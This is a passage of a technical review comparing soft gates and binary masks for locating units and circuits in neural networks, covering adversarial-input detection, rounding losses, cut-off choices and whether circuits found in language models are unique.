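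Breiman's paper also contains an argument for soft factors. Breiman calls a method stable if small changes in the data lead to small changes in the resulting equation. Choosing a subset of predictors is unstable, since leaving out one observation can change which predictors are kept. Ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients and removes none, is very stable, and the garrote is in between. In equations for predicting ozone levels in Los Angeles, subset selection kept 5 of 44 terms and the garrote kept 7. Both equations had a strong temperature term and little else in common, yet their estimated prediction errors were similar, at 10.0 and 9.0. A zero in either equation is therefore weak evidence that the term is irrelevant.

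### Gates as evidence of tampering

Real networks have far too many interacting units for this kind of calculation. Researchers have instead used gates to detect adversarial inputs, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The researchers know which inputs were altered, so they can check whether the detector is correct. If the sizes of the gates reflect how the network processes an input, a detector should do better with the sizes than with the mask alone.

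Wang and colleagues expected an altered image to have gates like those of the original in the lower layers and like those of the wrong class in the upper layers. They confirmed this for a photograph of a tabby cat altered so that VGG-16 would label it "car wheel". When the wrong class was "tiger cat", the difference was much harder to see because the two classes have similar gates. They therefore tested detection only on targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong class, and picked that class at random so that it would usually be unlike the right one.

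Their detector is an ordinary classifier that uses an image's gates to classify the image as genuine or altered. They trained it on 1, 5 or 10 images from each ImageNet class, along with an altered copy of each, and tested it on one new image per class and its altered copy. They measured performance by the AUC, which is the probability that the detector gives a random altered image a higher score for being altered than a random genuine one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

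For VGG-16, the scores ranged from 0.879 to 0.919, compared with 0.847 for an earlier method. A larger test in the supplement by Wang and colleagues, with 50 training and 50 test images per class, gave scores of 0.908 to 0.929. The gates contain information about tampering, but as in the clustering experiments, Wang and colleagues never tried thresholding the gates.

### Binary gates on the same task

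Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, repeated the experiment with binary gates. In their network, a small module in each layer chooses which filters run on a given image. They used the same three types of detector and the same numbers of training images:

| Detector | Training images per class | Soft gates, VGG-16 | Soft gates, ResNet-50 | Binary gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
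| Random forest | 1 | 0.879 | 0.912 | 0.903 |
| | 5 | 0.894 | 0.919 | 0.941 |
| | 10 | 0.904 | 0.921 | 0.953 |
| AdaBoost | 1 | 0.887 | 0.915 | 0.909 |
| | 5 | 0.905 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| | 10 | 0.910 | 0.920 | 0.940 |
| Gradient boosting | 1 | 0.905 | 0.926 | 0.927 |
| | 5 | 0.919 | 0.932 | 0.921 |
| | 10 | 0.915 | 0.935 | 0.928 |

The binary gates did better than the soft gates of VGG-16 in all nine comparisons that Li and colleagues report. However, Li and colleagues had retrained their network, and part of the training objective used class labels to reward gates that reveal an image's class. That should make it easier to notice when an image's gates don't match its content. Wang and colleagues used neither retraining nor labels, so the experiment compares two differently trained networks as well as two kinds of gate.

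The comparison depends heavily on the choice of network. The soft gates scored 0.722 to 0.785 on AlexNet, 0.14 to 0.19 lower than on ResNet-50, while the binary gates beat the soft gates on VGG-16 by at most 0.049. Li and colleagues don't name the network behind their detection scores. They left out the soft gates' scores on ResNet-50, which the binary gates beat in only five of the nine cases.

In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) avoided retraining and applied both Distillation Guided Routing and their own binary method to the same AlexNet. Their method starts at the output for the predicted class and finds the smallest set of inputs that together supply at least half of the output's value. It then does the same for each selected neuron, layer by layer, back to the image. This produces a binary mask of neurons and connections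 from measured contributions, without training gates.

They then combined the masks of all correctly classified training images in a class into one mask for the class. For a new image, the detector receives two numbers per layer: the share of the image's selected connections that also belong to the mask of its predicted class, and the same share for the second most likely class. Altered images tend to have a low overlap with the mask of the predicted class and a high overlap with that of the second most likely class, which is often the true class.

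The binary masks worked better for most attacks. Their advantage was largest for untargeted attacks, which only have to make the network give any wrong answer. Wang and colleagues had left these attacks out. With the soft gates, images from untargeted attacks were almost indistinguishable from genuine ones on a two-dimensional map. The soft gates did slightly better only with the simplest detector, on images with a conspicuous patch and on random noise. They also took 106.4 seconds per image, compared with 1.43 for the binary masks.

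*Ptolemy* (2020), which shares authors with that study, reports similar results for faster versions of the binary method. Their AUC was 0.06 to 0.1 higher than that of the soft gates on AlexNet and 0.14 to 0.16 higher on ResNet-18. Detection scored 0.86 when the selected inputs had to supply 10 percent of each neuron's value, 0.94 at 50 percent and 0.91 at 90 percent. The score fell at 90 percent because large masks for different classes overlap and become harder to distinguish. So a binary mask also depends on an arbitrary setting, much as a soft gate depends on the penalty. Detection got worse when the attacker knew how the detector worked, as often happens with such defenses.

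Qiu and colleagues attribute their advantage to binary masks being easy to combine across images, whereas a channel's coefficient differs from image to image. This argument concerns convenience more than information. *DRNet* averaged the 2018 coefficients over 100 images per class without difficulty, and a detector could compare a new image's gates with those averages.

That comparison would have been fairer, because Qiu and colleagues gave the two detectors very different information. The binary detector received a few overlaps with a reference built from the whole training set, while the soft detector received 1,152 unprocessed gate values and no reference. The methods also select different units and differ in whether they measure contributions or learn gates. These experiments are therefore good evidence that the complete binary method detects tampering better than the complete soft method,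 but not that rounding a coefficient loses nothing.

### Real and binary values from the same gates

Biju, Sriram and colleagues (2022) come much closer to a clean test in *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection*, because they use real-valued and binary versions of the same gates. They worked with BERT, an early language model, after training it for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They mostly used a version with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, so each input has 144 gates.

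For each input, they freeze the model and train only the gates, so that the gated model gives the same answer as the full one. A trainable value $v$ between 0 and 1 determines each gate:

$$g = \frac{v^6}{v^6+(1-v)^6}$$

This gate is a noise-free version of the hard concrete gate. It is steep in the middle, so values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give gates of 0.08, 0.5 and 0.92.

Biju and colleagues don't penalize open gates. In the one-unit formula, a penalty of zero gives every contributing unit a gate of 1, whatever the size of its contribution. They get different values because they stop training after ten rounds and keep only the heads whose gates have risen fastest. The size of a gate in this method therefore reflects how fast training raised it.

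The mask then follows from a simple rule, with two exceptions:

1. Keep a head if its gate is at least 0.8 times the largest of the 144 gates.
2. If a layer would lose all its heads, keep the one with the largest gate, so that information can still pass through.
3. If the masked model gives a different answer from the full model, lower 0.8 in steps of 0.2 until the answers agree.

For 98 percent of inputs, a factor of 0.6 or more was enough. Most masks kept 20 to 40 heads. On a two-dimensional map, altered inputs were close to genuine inputs of the class the model had mistaken them for, with only moderate separation between the two groups.

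The detector receives three groups of features. The first is the 144 gates, either as the real values $v$ or as the binary mask. For the second, Biju and colleagues reverse the mask in the middle four layers, switching active heads off and inactive ones on, and record the model's answer and confidence. They expected this to disturb altered inputs more than genuine ones. For the third, they attach small classifiers to the earlier layers of the model with the reversed heads, and record how often the classifiers' answers change from layer to layer and how often they match the full model's answer.

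The detector was tested on ten datasets with eleven kinds of attack, from misspellings to replacing words with synonyms. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Real values only | All features, binary mask | All features, real values |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 82.87 | 85.59 | 90.74 |
| Yelp | 80.23 | 84.30 | 87.68 |
| AG News | 83.11 | 90.47 | 91.78 |
| MRPC | 76.35 | 80.27 | 84.61 |
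| IMDb | 74.54 | 73.78 | 81.18 |
| SNLI | 80.83 | 75.64 | 82.50 |
| RTE | 74.44 | 77.21 | 80.43 |
| MNLI | 66.95 | 66.85 | 72.61 |
| QQP | 66.41 | 71.88 | 75.27 |
| QNLI | 79.65 | 81.42 | 86.07 |

Replacing the real values with the mask lowered accuracy on all ten datasets, by 1.3 to 7.4 points and by 4.5 on average. Each test set contained only about 60 to 250 altered inputs, so a drop on a single dataset could be chance, but a drop on all ten is hard to explain that way. On IMDb, SNLI and MNLI, the real values alone did better than the mask combined with both other groups of features, though the difference on MNLI was tiny. The paper gives no score for the binary mask alone, so we can't compare the two versions of the gates without the other features.

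This is the best evidence so far that coefficients contain useful information that a mask discards. But the loss is moderate, and the detector still averaged 78.7 percent accuracy with the mask. For comparison, accuracy fell by 8 points on average when Biju and colleagues stopped augmenting the detector's training data with spliced feature lists.

It is less clear what the additional information is. The real values cover all 144 heads, including the hundred or more that the mask switches off, so they distinguish a head that nearly passed the cut-off from one that fell far below it. The mask also removes the overall level of the gates, because the cut-off is relative to the largest gate. If all the gates rose half as far for one input as for another, the two masks could be identical.

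That overall level may depend on the model's confidence, as it did in the two-class example. When a model is nearly certain of its answer, the loss has little slope and the gates barely move. Attacks that stop as soon as the answer changes tend to leave the model uncertain, so the gates might move further on those inputs. The detector could then use the real values to recognize low confidence, without learning anything about which heads matter. The features include the reversed model's confidence but not the full model's, so adding the full model's confidence to the binary version would be an easy way to measure how much of the 4.5 points it explains.

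## What is lost when soft gates are rounded

In the network with two units that contribute 1 and 0.9, the best soft gates without an upper limit were 1.85 and 0, which gave an output of 1.85 instead of the full network's 1.9. Rounding them to 1 and 0 cuts the output to 1, because it removes the first unit's amplification without switching the second unit back on. With gates limited to 1, the best values were 1 and 0.94. Rounding these to 1 and 1 raises the output only from 1.84 to 1.9, which matches the full network exactly.

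### Three sources of loss

A poor mask can result from badly trained soft gates, from a difference between the best soft solution and the best hard one, or from the conversion itself. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) defines a separate gap for each of these causes. In a differentiable logic gate network, each neuron applies logical operations such as AND and OR to two inputs. During training, it outputs a weighted mixture of all its possible operations, usually 16, and afterwards it keeps only the one with the largest weight.

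The definitions carry over to gates on units if the loss is the mismatch plus the penalty:

- The training gap is the loss with the trained soft gates minus the loss with the best possible soft gates.
- The relaxation gap is the loss with the best soft gates minus the loss with the best mask. It is never positive, because every mask is also a possible setting of the soft gates.
- The discretization gap is the loss after rounding minus the loss before. This is the rounding gap, measured in loss.

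The three terms add up to how much worse the rounded mask is than the best mask. The two-unit network has only four masks, so we can work out every term. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the best mask keeps both units and has a loss of 0.1.

| Soft gates | Training gap | Relaxation gap | Rounding gap | Shortfall from best mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85 and 0 (fully trained) | 0 | −0.0062 | 0.3612 | 0.3550 |
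| 1.03 and 0.92 (stopped after 30 updates) | 0.0046 | −0.0062 | 0.0016 | 0 |
| 1 and 0.94 (fully trained, limited to 1) | 0 | −0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0 |

The gates whose training stopped early are a worse soft solution than the fully trained gates in the first row, but they give the best mask when rounded. Training soft gates for longer can therefore make the rounded result worse.

A rounding gap of zero doesn't guarantee a good mask. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) describes networks trained with straight-through estimators. These networks already use definite operations during training, so they have no rounding gap, but the chosen operations may not be the best ones.

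Some of Gerlach's results depend on training the network and its operations together. On CIFAR-10, fixing every neuron's operation partway through training gave 0.7 to 1.8 points higher accuracy than doing so at the end. Gerlach suggests that training with definite operations is itself beneficial. When researchers gate a finished network to explain it, the weights are frozen, so only the other gates can adapt.

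### Gates that look decided

Gerlach proves that rounding soft gates can do serious damage however close they all are to 0 or 1, because many small changes can add up.

Rounding gates on units can change the output a lot even when each gate changes very little. Suppose 1,000 units each contribute 1 to a sum, and the output equals the sum up to 10 and then levels off. The full network's output is 10. Setting every gate to 0.01 also gives 10, with the same L1 penalty as a mask that keeps ten units. But rounding these gates to 0 reduces the output to 0. Gradient descent can easily end up near this solution, because if the units are identical and their gates all start at 1, the gates have the same gradient and shrink together. An L0 penalty would avoid this solution because it counts all 1,000 nonzero gates.

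Gerlach also measured the change in loss directly by fixing one neuron's operation at a time in image classifiers and leaving the rest soft. How mixed a neuron's operation had been was a poor predictor of this change, with rank correlations between 0.02 and 0.45 depending on the layer. The gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's output, multiplied by the change in that output, was a better predictor, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.99.

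This predictor is reliable only for small changes. When Gerlach used it to choose the operation rather than to check the one with the largest weight, it favored operations that changed the neuron's output a great deal, and many of them increased the loss. In the two-unit example, training settles at a gate of 1.85, where the slope of the loss is zero. The predictor therefore gives no increase in loss for rounding the gate to 1, when the actual increase is 0.36.

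### Hard concrete gates and a deterministic alternative

Hard concrete gates are meant to keep the rounding gap small by being exactly 0 or 1 much of the time during training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, argue that these gates have two drawbacks. They are random in training but fixed in use, so training optimizes a somewhat different network from the one that will run. For instance, a gate set midway between open and closed varies between 0 and 1 in training but stays at 0.5 once the noise is removed. The gates also can't exceed 1, which rules out solutions that amplify some units.

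Their alternative has no randomness. Each unit has one trainable number $z$, and its gate is $\text{ReLU}(z)$, which can be 0 or any positive value. A separate score between 0 and 1 determines how much the unit counts toward the target share of units to keep. The score is 0 for a gate of 0 and reaches 1 at a gate of $2\mu$, where $\mu$ starts at 0.5 and falls almost to zero during training. A gate of 0.4 counts as 0.36 of a unit at the start and as a whole unit once $\mu$ has fallen to 0.2. By the end, adding up the scores practically counts the nonzero gates, as the L0 penalty does. Another term penalizes scores between 0 and 1.

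Huang and colleagues introduced these changes one by one while removing 20 percent of the units from two language models with frozen weights. The table gives average accuracy on a set of benchmarks and perplexity, where lower is better. DeepSeekMoE-16B uses only some of its parts for each token.

| Gates | LLaMA-7B, accuracy (%) | LLaMA-7B, perplexity | DeepSeekMoE-16B, accuracy (%) | DeepSeekMoE-16B, perplexity |
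|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 65.96 | 12.62 | 62.28 | 9.05 |
| Hard concrete | 59.95 | 16.52 | 61.58 | 9.55 |
| Without randomness | 61.74 | 16.30 | 61.65 | 9.52 |
| Also without the upper limit | 63.92 | 15.36 | 61.80 | 9.42 |
| Also trained to imitate the full model | 64.13 | 15.20 | 61.84 | 9.38 |

Removing the randomness raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy by 1.8 points, although the same step added the penalty on intermediate scores, which may account for some of the gain. Removing the upper limit added another 2.2 points, and this second change accounted for more than half of the total accuracy improvement in both models.

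Much of the gain therefore comes from not rounding. Huang and colleagues remove the units whose gates are 0 and multiply the remaining gates into the weights. The learned gates are centered on 1, but some are close to 0 and others are above 1. This is a sensible way to make a model smaller and faster, but it is less helpful for finding out what the original model used, because the result is a rescaled network and not a part of the original. Huang and colleagues don't report how the model performs with every nonzero gate set to 1.

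Randomness isn't always harmful. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reduced the rounding gap in logic gate networks by 98 percent by adding random noise to the choice of operations and training with a straight-through estimator. Hard concrete gates, unlike straight-through ones, are often fractional during training, so fractional values may cause more of the mismatch than the noise does. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

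### A fixed budget for the gates

A penalty leaves the number of units to emerge from training. Soft top-k selection instead fixes a budget in advance. In the version by Struski, Bednarczyk and colleagues (2025), in *LapSum*, each unit has a trainable score $r_i$, and its gate is

$$p_i = F\!\left(\frac{r_i-b}{t}\right), \qquad \sum_i p_i = k,$$

where $k$ is the budget, $t$ is a temperature, and $b$ is a threshold that all units share. The function $F$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. It is $\tfrac12 e^{u}$ for $u \le 0$ and $1-\tfrac12 e^{-u}$ for $u > 0$, which is the cumulative Laplace distribution. For any set of scores, exactly one value of $b$ makes the gates add up to $k$, and a formula gives it directly once the scores are in order.

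Suppose three units have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the budget is 1. At a temperature of 0.5, their gates are 0.804, 0.173 and 0.023. At 0.1, they are 0.997, 0.003 and almost exactly 0. As the temperature approaches zero, the gates approach the mask 1, 0, 0. Because the units share a threshold, raising one unit's score lowers every other gate, so the size of a gate reflects how its unit's score compares with the others.

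In *Fast LapSum*, Antczak, Książek and colleagues (2026) emphasize that the budget fixes the sum of the gates, not how many are nonzero. In the example, all three gates are above zero at either temperature. When exactly $k$ units must be on, Antczak and colleagues use LapSum in a straight-through estimator. They tested this by searching for 100 pixels to change in a photograph so that a classifier would mislabel it. The search succeeded for 78.6 percent of images on one classifier, compared with 47.0 percent for the better of two earlier methods.

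Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, apply LapSum to the attention heads of DINOv2, a family of image models. They train with soft gates while the temperature falls, then keep only the $k$ heads with the highest scores and continue training. These are the ImageNet accuracies when the smaller model also learned to imitate the full one:

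| Heads kept | Small model, 72 heads (%) | Base model, 144 heads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80.72 | 84.14 |
| 48 | 79.39 | 81.99 |
| 36 | 78.94 | 81.32 |
| 24 | 77.99 | 80.58 |
| 12 | 71.78 | 77.54 |
| 6 | 68.86 | 72.97 |

The small model loses only 2.7 points with a third of its heads. RAPTOR replaces groups of layers with fewer blocks and runs each block repeatedly. It reached 81.2 percent on the base model with 24 heads, slightly more than LapSum, but needed nearly twice as much computation.

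These results don't show how large the rounding gap was, because Książek and colleagues report accuracy only after the final stage of training. In that stage the attention heads stayed frozen, but other parts of the network could adjust to the missing heads. It is also unclear how much the gradual sharpening helped, since their best settings ranged from dropping the temperature immediately to cooling gradually over nine epochs (passes through the training data).

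*Extracting Local Reasoning Chains of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that trains soft scores for filters and layers, removes those with small scores, and copies the remaining filters from the original network. The method aims to remove at least 95 percent of the network. Because it doesn't train the remaining filters further, any damage from rounding still shows in the result, and a researcher explaining the original network needs to see that damage.

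### Choosing the cut-off

Two reasonable rules can turn the same trained gates into different masks. *ConSA*, the method for limiting attention heads to recent words, keeps a hard concrete gate if its location is above 0. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a lower cut-off, about −1.6 with the settings of Louizos and colleagues, where a gate is open exactly half the time during training. The first rule would set a gate with a location of −1 to 0, and the second would set it to 1. That gate is open 65 percent of the time during training, but its value without noise is only 0.22.

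Researchers can also choose the cut-off that gives a desired result. Edge Pruning picks the cut-off that keeps a given share of the connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses hard masks throughout training, then runs a binary search for the number of units the circuit needs to meet a performance target.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how much the choice of threshold matters for ACDC, which removes a connection if doing so changes the output by less than the threshold. They studied five language models that had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, and compared the circuits for rare and common words. For each model they tried eleven thresholds and discarded any threshold if another gave a smaller and more faithful circuit. They chose among the remaining thresholds using a separate mixture of words,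 so that the choice wouldn't favor any of the groups they wanted to compare.

Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three, but it changed the measure of how well circuits worked on other groups of words by at most 5.5 percentage points. The finding that circuits transfer between groups is therefore fairly robust to the choice of threshold, while a statement such as "the task uses 500 connections" would depend heavily on it.

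Cutting off a ranked list can also leave pieces that don't fit together, such as a unit that is on while everything that feeds it is off. Bayat Makou and colleagues give this as a reason for avoiding EAP-IG, which scores each connection separately. At the same circuit size, EAP-IG recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the accuracy of the models with more than 160 million parameters, compared with 79 to 99 percent for ACDC. Rounding learned gates one at a time carries the same risk. Biju and colleagues partly guard against it by requiring every layer to keep at least one head. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* addresses a related problem by turning off all the neurons in a block if the block's gate rounds to 0.

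Even hard gates have borderline cases. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) trains binary masks over 74,160 units of an image model, and the masks from two runs with identical settings differ on about 3 percent of them (roughly 2,200). The differences come from tiny variations in the order of calculations on graphics processors, which presumably switch units near the threshold on or off.

### Activations the network never produces

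The soft network can also be misleading. Suppose a unit's activation is always between 9 and 11. A gate of 0.5 reduces it to about 5, a value that later layers never received in training. Their response to it may help produce the right output, but the original network doesn't compute its output that way. A gate above 1 can have a similar effect. If a unit normally never exceeds 1, and some neuron becomes active only when that unit exceeds 1.5, a gate of 1.85 can activate the neuron.

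The replacement value matters here too. If the gate mixes the activation with the unit's average of 10 instead of with zero, a gate of 0.5 gives values between 9.5 and 10.5, which are all ordinary. Each unit's output is then realistic, although the combination of outputs may not be.

Several results suggest that the risk is real. When Khakzar and colleagues started the gates at random values between 0 and 1, the search found neurons that preserved the prediction but had little to do with the image. Huang and colleagues improved performance by removing the upper limit, which shows that rescaling units can help by itself. *Weights to Code* (2026) studies a transformer whose parts gradually settle on definite inputs as the temperature falls, so that the trained model can be turned into a readable program. The model already performs its task well when some parts have not yet settled. At that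 point, someone who looked only at accuracy could mistake a mixture of possible programs for a finished one.

This evidence is indirect. A better test would record the range of values that each layer receives when the full network processes ordinary inputs, then check how often the gated network's values fall outside it. If soft gates were faithful only when they pushed values outside that range, their good performance would be weak evidence of how the original network works. Hard masks that set attention heads to zero need the same test.

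## Whether there is one set of units to find

Searching with soft gates or binary masks relies on the assumption that a network uses a particular set of units for a task. If several sets could each support the task, a search returns one of them, and a second search may return another. Nam and colleagues saw this variation when they fitted soft gates to the same language models ten times. Most of the attention heads that looked necessary in at least one fit did not look necessary in all ten.

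### Fitting the gates twice

Their method, Causal Head Gating, puts one gate between 0 and 1 on every attention head and minimizes

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G)\;-\;\lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h).$$

Here $y$ is the correct text for the prompt $x$, and $G_h$ is the gate on head $h$. $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid, which turns a gate back into the unrestricted score that training adjusts. The first term is small when the gated model gives the correct text a high probability. The loss does not use the full model's output, so the gates can improve on the full model by turning off harmful heads.

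To tell heads that the task needs from merely harmless ones, whose gates may also stay near 1, Nam and colleagues fit the gates in three stages:

1. Fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$.
2. Continue from those gates with a positive $\lambda$, which pushes every gate toward 1. The result is $G^+$.
3. Return to the gates from step 1 and continue with a negative $\lambda$, which pushes every gate toward 0. The result is $G^-$.

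A head that the task needs keeps a high gate even under the push toward 0, and a harmful head keeps a low gate even under the push toward 1. If a head makes no difference, only the push acts on its gate, so the gate ends up high in the fit that pushes toward 1 and low in the fit that pushes toward 0. The table shows an invented pair of gate values for each role.

| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitation, $G^-$ | Interference, $1-G^+$ | Irrelevance, $G^+(1-G^-)$ |
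|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Interfering | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Irrelevant | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

The penalty acts on the score behind each gate and not on the gate itself, which makes intermediate values rare. Suppose that raising a head's gate from 0 to 1 lowers the first term by $s$, at a constant rate. Under the push toward 0, the gate $g$ can settle only where

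$$s\,g(1-g) = |\lambda|.$$

Since $g(1-g)$ is never more than 1/4, the gate falls almost to 0 if $s$ is less than four times $|\lambda|$. It settles at 0.72 if $s$ is five times $|\lambda|$, and at 0.89 if $s$ is ten times as large. No gate settles between the bottom of the range and 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 is less arbitrary here than for most soft gates.

### Ten fits of the same model

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used mathematics problems, syntax questions and commonsense questions as the three tasks, with ten random seeds for each combination of model and task.

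To check the heads' roles, they started from the gates in $G^+$ and switched heads on and off in order of their scores. Switching off facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, switching off interfering heads made it more likely, and switching off irrelevant heads changed little. This confirms the roles in the gated model, but a head may have a different role in the full model, where the other heads are at full strength.

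On average, 25.6 percent of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 for syntax, 27.4 percent for commonsense questions and 52.6 percent for mathematics. Most of the rest were irrelevant. These shares were similar in all four models, but the facilitating heads differed from one seed to the next. The table gives the percentage of heads that were facilitating in every seed, then the percentage that were facilitating in at least one.

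| Task | 1B | 3B | 3B, instruction-tuned | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.2 / 72.1 | 1.5 / 67.9 | 0.7 / 72.8 | 1.4 / 68.5 |
| Commonsense | 3.9 / 56.6 | 4.5 / 75.4 | 3.0 / 68.2 | 18.7 / 60.3 |
| Mathematics | 38.3 / 81.1 | 24.6 / 75.1 | 18.3 / 74.4 | 25.3 / 75.0 |

Some of this contrast would appear with any noisy method, because over ten seeds each head has ten chances to be selected and ten to be left out. If every seed selected a random quarter of the heads for syntax, about 95 percent would be selected at least once and practically none every time. The seeds therefore agree more than they would by chance, but much less than they would if the model had one fixed set of heads for syntax.

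Some heads reversed their role between seeds. In the 1B model, 72.1 percent of heads were facilitating for syntax in at least one seed, and 57.2 percent were interfering in at least one. These figures total 129.3 percent, so at least 29 percent of heads were both, almost always in different seeds. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active, and they recommend running several fits.

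Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, use the method to make models less confident in their wrong answers. They fit gates separately to confident errors and confident correct answers, apply a cut-off of 0.5, and switch off typically six to eight heads. They report that this improved calibration in three models and maintained accuracy. But their rule labels a head as interfering when $G^+$ is high and $G^-$ is low, which is the original definition of an irrelevant head. They also rank heads by the larger of the two gates, so heads that meet the original definition of interfering, with both gates low, come last. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that interfering heads cause overconfidence.

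### Separating two versions of a task

A model can learn from ten examples that it should give the plural of a word, or it can follow an instruction to do so. Gates fitted to either version may include both the heads that work out what the task is and the heads that produce the plural. A contrastive version of Causal Head Gating tries to separate them by fitting one set of gates to minimize

$$\text{loss on the version to keep} \;-\; \text{loss on the version to forget}.$$

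Nam and colleagues fitted these gates to five word tasks, such as translation and antonyms, and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task was plurals, gates fitted to keep the examples version lowered accuracy with examples only from 98 to 92 percent, but lowered accuracy with instructions from 98 percent to 0. Gates fitted to keep the instructions version lowered accuracy with examples from 98 percent to 0, but also lowered accuracy with instructions from 98 to 21 percent. Across the six tasks, accuracy on the version the gates were fitted to keep held up in four cases when that version used examples and in three when it used instructions.

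The two versions therefore depend on partly different heads. But the objective rewards any damage to the version being forgotten, so training may have found an easy way to break it, and the heads that the gates turn down may not be the ones that normally perform the task.

### Working circuits with little in common

Finding different heads in each run could simply mean that the search is unreliable. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for different circuits. They learned a binary mask over the connections of GPT-2, then learned another with an extra penalty for reusing connections from the first. The task was again to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names.

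Each circuit chose the right name every time when all connections outside it were set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of about 32,500 connections and shared only 96. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits had accuracies of 91 to 100 percent and shared 5 to 11 percent of their combined connections.

However, the two circuits are not simply backups for each other. Removing the first circuit from the full model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, but accuracy falls to 46 percent, slightly worse than guessing. The second circuit works when everything else is set to zero, but evidently not when most of the network is running without the first. It may need the 96 shared connections, or other parts of the network may interfere with it. The training objective also rewards circuits whose removal ruins performance.

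The paper's evidence against any common core is weaker. Twenty searches without the extra penalty found circuits of about 987 connections on average, and only 20 connections appeared in all twenty circuits. With the penalty, 11 connections appeared in all twenty. But those 11 alone produced the right name more than 90 percent of the time, and three of them produced it 86.7 percent of the time. The three run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to an attention head in the eleventh layer, and from that head to the output.

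Chen, Jin and colleagues emphasize that removing any one of the three connections from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8 percent or more. But removing any two lowers it to about 31 percent, so the full model needs at least two of the three to stay accurate. The researchers did find working circuits that lack all three, but only after dividing the task in two by the order of the names. The results fit a small shared core surrounded by many interchangeable connections at least as well as they fit no core at all.

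Their theoretical explanation is that a large network has far more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs. For example, suppose we choose six units out of twelve, and each contributes a whole number from 1 to 10 to the output. There are 924 possible choices but at most 55 possible totals, so at least one total comes from 17 or more different sets. If a small change in the total would not change the model's answer, even more sets are equivalent.

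The training objective also affects how much the circuits overlap. With Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits for the names task shared 34 percent of their combined connections when training matched the model's full set of word probabilities, compared with 6.4 percent when training only rewarded the right name. Matching the full output seems to rule out many alternatives, though those circuits were also larger.

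### One mechanism or several

Two circuits with different connections may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that this explains the differences they found between circuits for rare and common words. When they extracted three circuits from the same group of words in their largest model, using fresh examples each time, only 21 to 27 percent of the connections appeared in all three. Yet across their five models, circuits did about as well on the examples from another extraction as on the examples used to extract them.

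They also isolated the connections that appeared in the circuit for only one group of words. In the largest model, adding these connections to the core shared by all groups raised accuracy by 0.756 on that group and by 0.733 on the others. Connections specialized for rare words, for example, should have helped much less with common ones. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same tests did detect separate mechanisms in those models.

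*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for the names task in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied the search objective, replacement values, measure of success and other defensible settings. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their combined connections. The behavior was attributed mainly to early layers in about 48 percent of the circuits and mainly to late layers in 44 percent.

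Mahale then compared which examples the circuits got right. On average, two circuits agreed on 60 percent of examples, but two unrelated circuits with the same accuracies would agree nearly as often. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. If the circuits were different views of one mechanism, they should mostly succeed and fail on the same examples.

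Mahale's result is less decisive than it looks, because a third of the circuits had only ten connections and the least accurate were right about half the time. Circuits that can't do the task aren't evidence that there are several ways to do it. Kappa stayed below 0.05 for larger circuits too, but the most accurate agreed on 92 percent of examples, so their low kappa comes mostly from their few mistakes. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only the words and used one search method with thresholds chosen for good performance, so their result is better evidence about circuits that work. Mahale's is more useful for judging how much a published circuit depends on the analyst.

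Whether there is one set to find also depends on the size of the units. Li and Subramani found that removing one task's circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks damaged an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit, because the circuits contained largely the same MLP blocks. Circuits of individual neurons were specific to their tasks but varied from one input to the next. There may therefore be one stable set of large units, but it is not specific to any one task.

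Even a small group of neurons can be generic rather than specific to one answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* by Yavuz (2026), setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered a model's preference for the right capital city by 27 percent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The preference depended on their nearly constant output, which contained no detectable information about the particular city.

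### Units combined by AND, OR and addition

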